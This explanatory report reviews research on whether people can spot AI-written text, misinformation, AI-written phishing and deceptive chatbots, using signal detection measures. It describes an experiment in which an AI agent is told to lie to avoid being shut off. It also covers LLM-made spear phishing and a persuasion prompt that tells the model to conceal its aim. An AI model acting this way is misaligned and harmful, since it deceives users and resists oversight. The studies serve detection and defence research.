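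For text, the greater worry is whether training carries over to newer models, because the cues change so quickly. In the game by Dugan and colleagues, players found AI text easier to detect in recipes than in stories or news, partly because GPT-2 made practical mistakes. For example, a step might add cream that wasn't in the ingredient list. A student who learned to look for such mistakes in 2021 would seldom find them in a recipe by a leading model of 2026. Dugan says in Penn Engineering's *In Question* that the errors will continue to evolve and that people will have to keep training themselves.

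We can only guess from other experiments how trained readers would cope with new models or genres. One of the five experts in the study by Russell and colleagues failed when o1-Pro was introduced, and all five had far more experience than anyone could gain from 17 pairs. Ordinary readers in the study by Zhao and colleagues kept relying on length after it had stopped being useful. A change of genre could also make trained readers less accurate, as it did with the small model that Laubrock trained.

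Feedback exercises are easier to update than guides and checklists. Someone has to work out the new cues before rewriting a guide, but a feedback exercise only needs new texts with known authors. The Czech participants improved within a single session without receiving any explanations. If the skill fades or goes out of date, people could repeat the exercise with each new generation of models.

To find out whether training works, researchers could train people on one model's texts and test them a month later on texts by that model and its successor. People should judge the texts one at a time, and half should be human-written so that the test also measures how often people mistake human writing for AI. Suspicion is much easier to produce than skill, so a comparison group could receive only a warning that AI text is common. This would show how much of any rise in the share of AI texts people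 identify comes from suspicion.

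## Games that teach people to spot misinformation, and whether more suspicion is a gain

Research on fake news has gone further than research on AI text in separating skill from suspicion. Participants in fake-news experiments judge whether a headline or post is true, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote it. Many of them rated both true and false items before and after training, so researchers can calculate how much the training improved discernment and how much it just made people answer "false" more often.

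### How the games work

Much of this training applies inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s. The training exposes people to weak examples of manipulation in the hope that they will resist it later, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus so that it can fight off a stronger one.

In Bad News, a free browser game that takes about 15 minutes, the player acts as a producer of fake news who tries to gain followers and loses if their credibility falls to zero. The player chooses which stories to post and earns a badge for each of six techniques: impersonating people, using emotional language, setting groups against each other, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. Go Viral! is similar but takes about five minutes, deals only with COVID-19 and covers three techniques: fearmongering, fake experts and conspiracy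 theories. People have played Bad News more than a million times. Go Viral! has had support from the World Health Organization and the UK Cabinet Office.

Early tests looked encouraging. Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), in *Good News about Bad News*, had 196 people rate 18 fake headlines before and after playing either Bad News or an unrelated game. Bad News players trusted the fake headlines less afterwards, and the researchers concluded that the players had become better at spotting misinformation techniques. Participants also rated three true posts, but the researchers did not report those ratings.

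Maertens et al. (2020) do report ratings of real news in a supplement to a similar study. Among Bad News players, the average rating fell from 5.71 to 5.30 on a seven-point scale. The researchers considered this measure unreliable because it covered too few items, and pointed to a related study in which ratings of real news rose after the game.

### The reanalysis with ROC curves

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the raw data from five papers on the two games. They measured discernment by the area under each participant's ROC curve, and bias by a score called B″D:

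B″D = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF]

Here H is the share of true items that the participant accepts, and F is the share of false items they accept. The score is 0 for someone with no bias and rises towards 1 as the person rejects more items of both kinds. The table shows the average changes, in standard deviations. The intervals for the difference follow from the published test statistics.

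| | Discernment | Lean towards "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Eight groups that played Bad News or Go Viral! | +0.17 | +0.57 |
| Five groups that played Tetris or nothing | +0.09 | +0.16 |
| Difference | 0.08 (about −0.2 to 0.4) | 0.41 (about 0.1 to 0.7) |

The games clearly made people more suspicious of all news. It is less certain whether they improved discernment, although the paper's title states that they do not. The difference of 0.08 is not statistically significant, but the interval includes a modest gain.

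The largest group, 13,564 people who answered a survey built into Bad News, did improve slightly, with their average area under the curve rising from 0.88 to 0.91. But they rated only five items, three false ones that the researchers had invented and two major news stories that most players already knew were true. Even a player who had become suspicious of everything would have had little reason to doubt those two stories, so the extra suspicion showed up mainly on the false items and looked like an improved ability to tell true from false.

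Average ratings can be misleading even when the true items are less obvious. Suppose a reader with a d' of 2 accepts 93 percent of true items and 31 percent of false ones, then becomes more cautious without learning anything. The reader now accepts 84 percent of true items and 16 percent of false ones. Acceptance has fallen by 15 points for false items and 9 for true ones, so the gap has widened from 62 to 68 points. A researcher who looked only at the gap would report better discernment, although d' is still 2. The gap changes because the ROC curve is bowed, so moving along it can change the two rates by different amounts.

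Modirrousta-Galian and Higham offer two explanations for the extra suspicion. Players may judge the evidence as before but require more of it before calling an item true. Or every item may seem less true to them, for example because they now notice manipulation techniques where there are none. The ratings fit both explanations equally well. The tests may also have contributed, since most of the Bad News studies used more false items than true ones and participants may have noticed. That can't explain the results for Go Viral!, where suspicion rose even though the numbers of true and false items were equal.

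### New tests in Canada and India

The reanalysis depended on headlines that other people chose, so new experiments are important. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) describes four parallel replications by undergraduate teams in Canada. Each team wrote or updated its own posts, and 353 students rated 24 false and 8 true ones before and after playing Bad News or Tetris.

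All four teams confirmed the original result that players of Bad News believed false posts less than before. Belief in false posts fell by 0.58 standard deviations on average, but belief in true posts fell by almost as much, 0.51. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well players told true posts from false ones, did not change. In a Bayesian test, the data were about eight times as likely if the game had no effect on discernment as if it had one.

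An earlier study in India seemed to be an exception. Iyengar and colleagues had 1,002 people rate one set of Indian headlines before playing Bad News and another set afterwards, and discernment improved by 0.45 standard deviations. Everyone saw the sets in the same order, so the second set might have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, repeated the test with the same headlines and 150 Indian participants, but reversed the order of the sets for about half of them. Discernment, measured by the area under the curve, was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, and suspicion didn't rise significantly either.

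This result makes the large Indian gain doubtful but doesn't explain it. If the second set had been easier, the 74 people who saw the sets in the original order should have improved too, but they didn't. Each set also contained only two true and six false headlines, so one unusual headline could change a participant's score a lot. Seabrooke and colleagues consider this small number of items a major weakness of this line of research, including their own experiment.

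### Practice with feedback

The same researchers also tried showing people many examples and telling them which were true, instead of teaching them rules about manipulation. Their first attempt, *Effects of Inductive Learning and Gamification on News Veracity Discernment* (Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke, 2023), was an experiment with 282 people. It found no difference in discernment between people who had practised with feedback, people who had played Bad News and people who had done neither.

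A longer exercise did better. In *An Inductive Learning Intervention to Improve News Veracity Discernment* (Modirrousta-Galian, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2026), participants read 32 headlines labelled true or false, then classified another 32 and learned after each answer whether they were right. Nobody told them what to look for. Across three experiments with 1,135 people in the United States, those who had practised were better than control groups at telling true new headlines from false ones, by 0.24 standard deviations (interval 0.12 to 0.35).

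Trained participants also leaned more towards answering "false", by 0.43 standard deviations. The researchers think this was mostly a by-product of learning, because training that makes false headlines less believable and leaves true ones alone improves discernment and also raises the total number of "false" answers. That fits the first experiment, where ratings of true news hardly changed. It fits the third less well, because belief in true news also fell significantly, though by less than belief in false news. In a further study, participants who did the exercise without labels or feedback became more suspicious, but their discernment did not improve, so looking at dozens of doubtful headlines may be enough to make people wary.

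The gains were small compared with those from a similar exercise on AI-generated faces, where the largest was 1.82 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that people can learn to see the oddities in a synthetic face, but can't learn whether vaccines contain microchips by studying examples of other news stories. That takes some knowledge of vaccines. Recognising AI text may be more like recognising synthetic faces, since at least some of the signs of who wrote a text are in the text itself.

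### The defenders' reply

Supporters of inoculation responded with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It reports that both games and short videos improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical or more credulous in general. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes a graph in which the ROC curve for trained participants bows further outwards than the curve for untrained ones at every level of bias.

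Simchon and colleagues separated discernment from bias, so the problem with average ratings cannot explain their result. Part of the disagreement may come from the amount of data, since an analysis of 33 experiments can detect a gain too small to detect in 13 groups. An earlier meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues estimated that inoculation improved discernment by about 0.20 standard deviations, which is within the interval from Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's reanalysis. The two sides may therefore be closer on discernment than they appear, but they contradict each other on bias, where one finds a clear rise in suspicion after the games and the other finds none.

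The choice of test items probably matters as much as the amount of data. A game that teaches people to distrust emotional language will improve their scores if the false items in the test are emotional and the true ones are dry, but the rule is less useful outside the test. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues cite an analysis of 141,208 headlines about COVID-19 from reputable news sources, in which only 18 percent were emotionally neutral. Emotional language is therefore a poor sign of false news, and a reader who follows the rule strictly will reject a lot of accurate reporting.

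Stafford also points out that all 33 experiments come from one extended research group, so if their items share a flaw, adding more experiments won't remove it. He has no specific flaw in mind, and the meta-analysis made him somewhat more inclined to think that inoculation works. The same caution applies to the critics' work, because the reanalysis, the Indian test and the practice experiments all come from current or former University of Southampton researchers. This makes the four Canadian replications especially valuable.

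Researchers also differ in what they ask participants to judge. Some ask whether an item is true or reliable, while the Go Viral! studies asked whether it was manipulative. Whether a story is true doesn't determine whether it is manipulative. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* reports on Bad Vaxx, a game about manipulation in claims about vaccines. In three trials with 2,326 people, players became better at telling vaccine misinformation from other content and more confident when judging how manipulative it was.

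Recognising manipulation doesn't always help people judge truth. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites five studies with 7,286 people in which inoculation against emotional manipulation helped participants recognise it. The inoculation improved their judgments of truth only when researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy.

The case against Bad News is therefore stronger than the case against inoculation in general. Outside researchers who ran new tests of the game found no improvement in discernment, but some other forms of inoculation may well produce a small gain, particularly in recognising the techniques they teach. Both sides could settle the dispute by testing the games and videos on an agreed, large random sample of real news items, half of them true.

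### When more suspicion is worth having

A game that only makes people more suspicious could still be useful. How suspicious readers should be depends on how common the thing they are looking for is and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. For AI text, the right level of suspicion can be calculated exactly using signal detection theory.

Put the midpoint between the bell curves for human and AI text at 0, so that human texts centre on −d'/2 and AI texts on d'/2. An AI text is then e^(d'x) times as likely as a human text to leave an impression of strength x. The reader should answer "AI" when this ratio is greater than β, which is the odds that a text is human multiplied by the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss. At the best cut-off the two are equal, so e^(d'c) = β, and taking logarithms gives:

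c = ln(β) / d'

If half of all texts are AI-written and both mistakes are equally bad, β is 1 and the best criterion is 0. If only 10 percent are AI-written, the odds that a text is human are 9 to 1, so the best criterion is ln(9)/d', or about 2.2/d'. The reader should then be more reluctant to answer "AI", especially if their sensitivity (d') is low.

The experts in the study by Russell and colleagues had a d' of 3.20 and a criterion of 0.15 in a test where half the articles were AI-written. If only 10 percent of the articles were AI-written, their best criterion would be about 0.69. With their original criterion, they would make about 43 mistakes per 1,000 articles. With the best criterion, they would make only about 28, although they would catch 82 percent of the AI articles instead of 93 percent.

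For the non-experts, whose d' was 0.13, the best criterion would be about 17. No text would leave an impression that strong, so they should always answer "human". They would then be right 90 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent if they relied on their own judgment.

These calculations assume bell curves of equal width and a reader who knows how common AI text is, which few readers do. The table shows how often an "AI" verdict would be correct, depending on how common AI text is, if Russell and colleagues' readers kept the hit and false alarm rates from their first batch.

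| Share of texts that are AI-written | Non-experts' "AI" verdicts correct | Experts' "AI" verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 19% |
| 10% | 11% | 72% |
| 50% | 52% | 96% |
| 90% | 91% | 99.5% |

If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 articles and people wrote the other 900, the non-experts would correctly label about 57 of the AI articles "AI" but would also mislabel about 465 of the human ones. Their "AI" labels would be right 11 percent of the time, hardly better than picking articles at random. The experts would correctly label 93 AI articles and mislabel 36 human ones. More than a quarter of their "AI" labels would be wrong, even though they rarely mislabel human articles.

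When someone judges a text to be AI-written, that verdict multiplies the odds that it is by the person's hit rate divided by their false alarm rate. This ratio is about 23 for the experts and 1.1 for the non-experts. It is a good guide to how far to trust an accusation but a poor measure of skill, because it also rises when a person becomes more cautious about making one. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham describe how the same ratio misled researchers studying police line-ups, who concluded from it that witnesses did better when they saw suspects one at a time instead of all together. A later analysis with ROC curves found the opposite.

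### The cost of each mistake

A teacher who suspects a student of cheating should be more cautious still. If a false accusation is ten times as bad as a missed AI essay, and 10 percent of essays are AI-written, β is 90. An expert with a d' of 3.20 should then use a criterion of about 1.4, which would catch 58 percent of the AI essays and wrongly accuse about one human author in 750. The last figure is rough because it depends on the far ends of the bell curves. With a d' of 0.95, the level the Czech participants reached after 17 pairs with feedback, the best criterion would be 4.7, which is so high that a teacher with that level of skill should accuse nobody based on the writing alone.

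For a person who receives an email asking for money, by contrast, missing a fraudulent request is worse than a false alarm, which may lead only to an unnecessary phone call. Suppose that one such request in 20 is fraudulent and that paying a fraudster is 100 times as bad as making an unnecessary call. β is then 0.19, and the best criterion for someone with a d' of 1 is about −1.7. That person should check 98 percent of the fraudulent requests and 88 percent of the honest ones. More suspicion helps here even without any gain in skill, because the person can check before deciding.

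News readers are usually in a different position. Seabrooke and colleagues point out that most people come across far more true news than false, so a game that makes everyone more sceptical could do more harm than good. If 5 percent of 1,000 news items are false, the cautious reader with a d' of 2 believes about 7 fewer false items under the stricter cut-off but rejects 87 more true ones. The change is worthwhile only if believing a false item is at least 12 times as bad as rejecting a true one.

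In a test with equal numbers of true and false items, the same change would reduce total mistakes. Many tests of Bad News used mostly false items, which makes suspicion look even more useful. Mistakes about some claims also do more harm than mistakes about others. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that rejecting good evidence for COVID-19 vaccines is more harmful than believing that phone masts cause the disease.

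### Suspicion in everyday life

In ordinary correspondence, most people seem to suspect AI too little. In an experiment with AI-generated messages, Molnar and his colleague Jiaqi Zhu told one group of readers that a person had written the messages, another that AI had, a third that it could be either, and a fourth nothing about the author. People who knew that a message came from AI often thought the sender lazy or insincere. Those told nothing judged the sender as favourably as those who thought a person had written the message.

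Frequent users of AI were no more suspicious than people who rarely or never used it. They may know that a chatbot can write an apology, but it doesn't seem to occur to them that a chatbot wrote the one they are reading. Molnar notes that people may be much more suspicious in other settings, such as universities.

Not suspecting AI can be reasonable. If AI writes only a small share of personal messages and readers can barely recognise it, they will make the fewest mistakes by assuming that a person wrote each one. As AI messages become more common, this assumption will be wrong more often, and eventually most of the time, but readers may not notice the change from the messages themselves.

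Some readers become suspicious without prompting. *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, from September 2026, examines 863 reviews that gave one to three stars to Amazon bestsellers. About 4.4 percent of them alleged that AI had written the book. The share was 35 percent for books about generative AI, though only 37 of the reviews were in that category. Gardening books had the second-highest share of the eight categories, at 5.7 percent. Because the study covers prominent negative reviews, it doesn't show what share of all readers were suspicious.

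It also doesn't establish how many accusations were correct. Some reviewers gave specific evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist or passages that looked like pasted chatbot replies. Others used "AI-generated" as a general insult for formulaic writing. Complaints about shallow content were more common in reviews that alleged AI authorship than in other negative reviews. So a person who writes a dull book may face the same accusation as someone who publishes a chatbot's output.

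A false accusation can damage a named author's reputation and sales, and a good average rating can hide the dispute. The book with the most accusations had 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews mentioned AI. Several accusations against the same book are little better than one when the reviewers have little skill at spotting AI writing. If 10 percent of books were AI-written and ten readers with the non-experts' hit and false alarm rates all independently called a book "AI", they would have only a 22 percent chance of being right. Two of Russell and colleagues' experts who agreed independently would be right about 98 percent of the time. Book reviewers can also read earlier reviews before writing their own, so their accusations may not be independent. A prompt left in the published text is far better evidence than any number of complaints about style, and anyone can check it.

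## Whether people notice when an AI-written message is deceptive

When someone gets a request for money or reads a claim about vaccines, whether the sender is trying to deceive them matters more than who wrote the text. Depending on what they can check, people can be much better at judging whether a message is deceptive than at recognising AI writing, or hardly better than chance.

People are poor at catching one another's lies. Bond and DePaulo's 2006 meta-analysis found that people without special aids or training were right about 54 percent of the time when judging whether someone was lying. They recognised 47 percent of lies and 61 percent of truthful statements. With lies as the signal, their sensitivity (d') was about 0.2 and their response bias (c) was about 0.18, meaning they could barely tell lies from truth and leaned towards believing what they heard.

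*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) explains this tendency with truth-default theory, which says that people assume honesty until something makes them suspicious, such as an inconsistency or a warning from someone else. The judges in lie-detection studies usually had little evidence beyond how a stranger spoke and behaved, whereas readers of a false text can sometimes compare it with what they already know.

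### False claims

An early experiment with GPT-3 shows how much this knowledge can help. In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) had 697 people judge tweets on eleven topics, including climate change, vaccines and autism, and the flat Earth. Half of the 220 tweets were true and half false, and GPT-3 had written half of each kind. Respondents said whether each tweet was accurate and whether a Twitter user or an AI had written it. The table gives d' and c calculated from the average scores.

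| Judgement | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this human tweet false? | 92% | 28% | 1.99 | −0.41 |
| Is this GPT-3 tweet false? | 89% | 16% | 2.22 | −0.12 |
| Did AI write this tweet? | 37% | 37% | 0 | 0.33 |

Respondents could not tell whether a person or an AI had written the tweets, but they were good at telling true tweets from false ones. They seem to have sensed this; after the survey and before seeing their scores, they had become more confident that they could spot disinformation and much less confident that they could spot AI text.

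In the paper, respondents were more likely to believe tweets written by GPT-3 than tweets written by humans, whether the tweets were true or false. They believed 11 percent of GPT-3's false tweets, compared with 8 percent of the human ones, and 84 percent of its true tweets, compared with 72 percent. They were no worse at separating true from false when GPT-3 was the author. One likely reason they believed GPT-3 more often is that it wrote more clearly, since they needed about 20 seconds to judge one of its tweets and 26 seconds for a human one. A propagandist would still benefit from using GPT-3, because the three-point difference means that respondents believed over a third more of its false tweets.

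The d' is probably high largely because of the topics. Most people already know that the Earth isn't flat, however good the argument that it is. On the AI-written news fragments in *Interrupting the Chain*, where prior knowledge helped less, d' for truth was about 1.1. The survey also told respondents to look for disinformation, which may be why they leaned towards answering "false", although people usually lean towards belief.

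Many older studies cannot separate these effects. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes experiments in which people found AI-generated news at least as credible as human-written news. If readers also find a model's accurate reports more credible, these ratings are weak evidence of whether they can spot its false ones.

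Recognising AI text could still help in another way, if people who recognise it read it more critically. Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, looked for such a link among 99 Polish university students. Each student read one GPT-4 dialogue in which someone asks for advice about exercise and mental health. One version was accurate, another contained doubtful claims, such as that exercise "detoxifies the brain", and a third contained invented science, such as that electromagnetic fields from muscles realign the nerves.

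Students rated the accurate dialogue 5.30 out of 7 for credibility, the doubtful one 3.73 and the invented one 3.36. So they noticed that something was wrong with the last two, but the difference between those two ratings was small enough to be chance. Students' willingness to share the dialogue did not differ significantly between the three versions.

Afterwards, 62 percent of the students said that the dialogue involved an AI, and 28 percent took it for a conversation between two people. The average credibility rating was 4.11 among those who recognised the AI and 4.18 among those who thought both speakers were human. Recognising the AI therefore seems to have given no protection, which fits the view that detection matters little, but the test was weak. Only about 28 students thought both speakers were human, so the data are compatible with a difference of roughly 0.7 points in either direction,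 nearly half the gap between the accurate and the doubtful dialogue. The study also included no dialogues between humans, so it can't show how often students would have mistaken one for a dialogue with an AI.

Students who scored higher on intellectual humility, meaning they admitted their views on health might be wrong, gave lower ratings to the two pseudoscientific dialogues (correlations of −.39 and −.46) but not to the accurate one. Humility was unrelated to whether they recognised the AI. If larger studies confirm this pattern, tending to doubt one's own knowledge may protect people better than being able to recognise AI prose. However, each version had only 33 readers, and Rządeczka and colleagues call the result suggestive.

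### Phishing emails

A phishing email imitates a trusted sender to get the reader to open a harmful link, give away a password or send money. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) asked 70 people in the United States to rate how suspicious emails seemed on a scale from 1 to 5, without telling them the study was about AI. Half the participants saw three personalised phishing emails written by language models, and the other half saw three phishing emails that fraudsters had sent. Everyone also rated two harmless emails from the archive of the energy company Enron.

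| Group | Phishing emails | Harmless emails | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw real phishing | 4.44 | 2.83 | +1.61 |
| Saw AI phishing | 2.75 | 3.11 | −0.36 |

Participants easily identified the ordinary phishing, but on average they found the AI emails slightly less suspicious than the harmless ones. They also judged the examples in the AI group more realistic (4.17 against 3.77). The two groups scored about the same on a phishing quiz, so a difference in knowledge is unlikely to explain the result.

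The AI emails were personalised and most real phishing is not, so personalisation may well account for much of the difference. Among the AI emails, the more personal ones aroused less suspicion (a correlation of −.49), as did those with a more credible sender (−.44). Emails that threatened the reader or came from an unknown admirer aroused some of the most suspicion.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) gives a better idea of what AI adds, because it includes emails by human experts. Recipients clicked on the link in 12 percent of the control emails, 54 percent of the experts' emails and 54 percent of the fully automated ones. The model only matched the experts in that experiment, so its advantage was that it saved labour.

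Participants in the study by Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues also had less information than a real recipient would. They read screenshots of emails meant for strangers, and the researchers had removed the links and personal identifiers for safety. A participant couldn't know whether a birthday in an email was real, or see that a link led to the wrong website. The harmless emails were other people's office correspondence, which may have looked odd without context. The result is good evidence that tone and wording no longer give phishing away, but it doesn't show how many recipients would fall for it.

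### Readers who can see the sender and the link

In another 2026 experiment, readers could see these details, and its data allow both d' and c to be calculated. For *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) invented an energy company, used ChatGPT 5.2 to draft emails to its staff, then checked and edited them. The model drafted both the phishing emails and the legitimate ones, in pairs on the same subject and in a similar tone, so recognising AI prose did not help readers tell them apart.

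Thirty people took a short interactive lesson on nine warning signs and then judged all the emails. On the 146 emails left after the researchers removed confusing ones, participants caught 74.7 percent of the phishing emails and mistook 11.2 percent of the legitimate ones for phishing. They could tell the two kinds apart quite well (d' of about 1.9) but still leaned towards trusting an email (c of about 0.28), even after a lesson about fraud and in a test where nearly half the emails were fraudulent.

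The study had no untrained group, so the effect of the lesson is unknown. Some cues, used alone, would have been nearly as accurate as the participants. For example, 74 percent of the phishing emails came from outside the company, compared with 18 percent of the legitimate ones. Someone who flagged every outside sender would have classified 78 percent of the emails correctly, while the participants managed 82 percent. Urgent language separated the two kinds about equally well. However, the researchers chose these proportions, and real companies receive plenty of legitimate email from outside.

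Additional warning signs, such as a link or a generic greeting, made phishing emails easier to detect, but each one in a legitimate email lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 32 percent. A fraudster who avoids urgency and writes from an address that looks internal will therefore be harder to catch, and participants missed many of the subtler phishing emails.

A d' of 1.9 would also be less impressive in a normal inbox. If 50 of 1,000 emails were phishing, readers with these hit and false alarm rates would catch about 37, miss 13 and wrongly flag about 106 legitimate emails. Given what a missed fraud can cost, readers should probably have been more suspicious.

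No published experiment seems to have repeated Spitale and colleagues' design with email, using honest and deceptive messages written by both people and a current model. So it is unclear whether AI phishing makes readers worse at telling deceptive emails from honest ones or mainly makes them more inclined to trust emails.

### Why checking works when style doesn't

According to *Cross-model evaluation of phishing detectors against LLM-generated emails*, older phishing emails often had spelling mistakes, awkward phrases or inconsistent formatting, while AI-generated ones can closely match ordinary business correspondence. Mistakes were a useful cue when fraudsters made more of them than banks did, but fraudsters can now easily avoid them by using a language model. Colleagues who write in a hurry still make mistakes, so a reader who treats mistakes as a sign of fraud may doubt an honest message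 and trust a fraudulent one.

Some studies reviewed in *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggest that AI-written phishing can keep a few small imperfections that make it look authentic. A reader who suspects any email that is too polished would miss these messages and wrongly suspect many careful writers. Businesses also use AI to write honest email, so AI authorship is no longer much evidence of fraud.

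Other features are harder for a fraudster to change because the fraud depends on them. However well written it is, the email has to get the recipient to visit a website, send money to an account or do something else that benefits the fraudster. The recipient can type the bank's address into a browser instead of following the link, or call a colleague on a number they already have. The wording of the email does not affect what the bank or the colleague then tells them. A health claim can be checked in much the same way, since the evidence about muscles and electromagnetic fields is the same whether a model or a doctor describes it.

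These checks can fail too. An email from a hacked account comes from the right address, so it is safer to confirm the request itself through another channel. Confirming the personal details in a message proves little, because a fraudster can find a birthday or a holiday on social media. People also check only if something prompts them to, so they may never check a message that arouses no suspicion. Chen and colleagues add that people sometimes click even when they recognise an email as phishing, and that few studies connect readers' judgements with what they do next.

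### Questioning a deceptive chatbot

In conversation, people can ask questions but may have no outside source to check the answers against. In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) turned this problem into a detective game at an Italian science festival. Players had to find out which of two AI agents had committed an offence, such as sending an insulting message from the festival's email account, and shut that agent off. Unlike in a Turing test, they knew that both agents were machines.

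Both agents ran on GPT-4.1 and were instructed to persuade the player to keep them running. One always had to tell the truth, while the other was allowed but not required to lie, so no trick question could force it to reveal itself. Players could ask each agent up to four questions, and neither agent saw the other's answers.

Players identified the deceptive agent in 235 of 415 completed sessions, or 56.6 percent. With the margin of error, the range is about 52 to 61 percent, so they did a little better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. For a choice between two agents, this corresponds to a sensitivity (d') of about 0.24, close to the 0.2 for lies between people. Because players had to pick one of the two agents, the game cannot measure their criterion, which is how readily they judge an agent deceptive.

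The deceptive agent nevertheless behaved differently, as averages over 2,269 answers show.

| Feature of the answers | Truthful agent | Deceptive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Answers with a hedge such as "perhaps" | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Questions back to the player, per answer | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The deceptive agent wrote slightly less, hedged more and often replied with a question instead of information. A simple classifier that used these features and the number of ellipses identified the deceptive agent in 75.6 percent of sessions, a d' of about 1. But the classifier had trained on hundreds of sessions labeled with the correct answers, while players learned the truth only after their verdict. Anyone could apply the rule of choosing the agent that wrote less, which was right 60.8 percent of the time, only four percentage points better than the players. The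 researchers tried this rule after they had the data.

Players mostly tested the agents' stories. In 65 percent of sessions they asked both agents mostly the same questions, which should have made differences in style easy to see, but this was not linked to better results. Asking about facts of the case, such as times or access records, didn't help either. Players who accused an agent directly were right in 50.6 percent of sessions, and those who didn't were right in 60.2 percent. This difference narrowly misses statistical significance, and the accusations may not have caused it, because players already on the wrong track may have been more likely to accuse.

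Emails call for checking the sender and the request, but style was the better guide in this game because players had no access records to open and no colleague to call. A question about the facts only produced another statement from the suspect, and style was the only evidence that the deceptive agent did not deliberately control. Style is unlikely to be dependable elsewhere, because anyone who sets up a deceptive chatbot can tell it to give full answers and avoid hedging. The differences in style also come from only one model and three invented cases.

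Outside such a game, most people have no warning that their partner may be lying. The British debate experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues is closer to that situation. In it, the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had lied. Together, the two experiments suggest that people can't reliably detect a deceptive chatbot from a conversation alone, even when they are looking for one.

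### Practice with an AI tutor

A chatbot can also help people recognise false claims, at least while they are using it. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested whether the benefit lasts. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged news headlines with pictures, half of them real and half AI-generated fakes. They first judged four items alone, then discussed the same items with GPT-4o, which searched the web and argued for the correct answer. They then judged new items without help.

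Accuracy rose by about 21 points during the discussions. The researchers had already removed every item that the chatbot got wrong, so participants could do well by agreeing with it. Participants who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81 percent of conversations. The experiment didn't include a chatbot that argued for the wrong answer, so it is unclear how many participants would have followed one.

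The help produced no measurable lasting improvement in skill. At the start of the last session, before any discussion, participants were 6.8 points less accurate than at the start of the first. The interval runs from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7, so there may have been no change, but any improvement was probably small. On the new items at the end of each session, accuracy fell by 15.3 points over the four weeks. Nearly all of this drop came from participants mistaking more fake news for real, while their judgements of real news stayed about the same. They had therefore become both more trusting and worse at telling real news from fake.

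Rani and colleagues suspect that people came to depend on the chatbot, but the experiment can't show this because it had no group that did the same task without AI. Participants may instead have grown tired or bored. The researchers also divided a pool of only 49 items between the sessions, so the fakes in the last session may have been harder. The study provides stronger evidence that this kind of help doesn't teach people than that it harms them.

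Participants judged their own progress poorly. About a quarter started out sceptical but came to believe over the four weeks that the AI was teaching them, though the group as a whole did not improve. A teacher or company that evaluates such a tool by asking users whether they learned could easily get the wrong answer.

The chatbot's method may have been part of the problem, since it supplied the answer and the evidence itself. Participants whose chatbot asked more guiding questions did better on later fakes (a correlation of .29), but this was one of many correlations the researchers tested and was barely statistically significant. Participants also had little practice, discussing only twelve items in a month, compared with 64 headlines in the exercise that improved discernment in experiments by Modirrousta-Galian, Seabrooke and colleagues. An AI tutor could offer as many examples as a learner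 wants, but no published study seems to have tested whether that would build a lasting skill.

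## Whether labels and warnings protect people from AI persuasion

If people can't tell from a conversation alone that a chatbot is misleading them, a company or regulator could add a label or warning beforehand. An authorship label is a notice that a message or chatbot is AI, and an intent warning is a notice that it may be trying to persuade them or has been told to. In recent experiments with chatbots, a label made almost no difference to persuasion, while warnings substantially reduced it. It is still unclear whether warned people get better at resisting bad arguments or just become harder to persuade of anything.

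### Recognising an attempt to persuade

The usual explanation of why warnings work is the persuasion knowledge model, which Friestad and Wright proposed in 1994. Over their lives, people learn what persuaders want and which tactics they use. When they recognise an attempt to persuade them, they use this knowledge to look for weak points, consider what the other side would say and give the message less weight. If they don't recognise the attempt, they may not use what they know.

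Suppose a friend recommends a phone. The listener will probably take the praise at face value, but will think again on learning that the friend earns a commission on each sale. The listener reconsiders because their idea of the praise's purpose has changed, even though the praise and the person giving it are the same.

On this account, knowing that a chatbot is an AI doesn't necessarily make people resist its persuasion. People ask chatbots for recipes and homework help, so the word "AI" isn't a sign that anyone wants to change their minds. A notice that only repeats what people already know should also have little effect.

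### One chatbot with three kinds of notice

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports the most direct test. In late July 2026, 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom chatted with GPT-5.6 Terra about one of 60 policies. The researchers chose policies on which chatbots had been especially persuasive in the British experiment by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. They also reused that study's most effective prompt, which instructed the model to argue with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Participants learned that the chat was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They had to complete two rounds and could continue for up to six.

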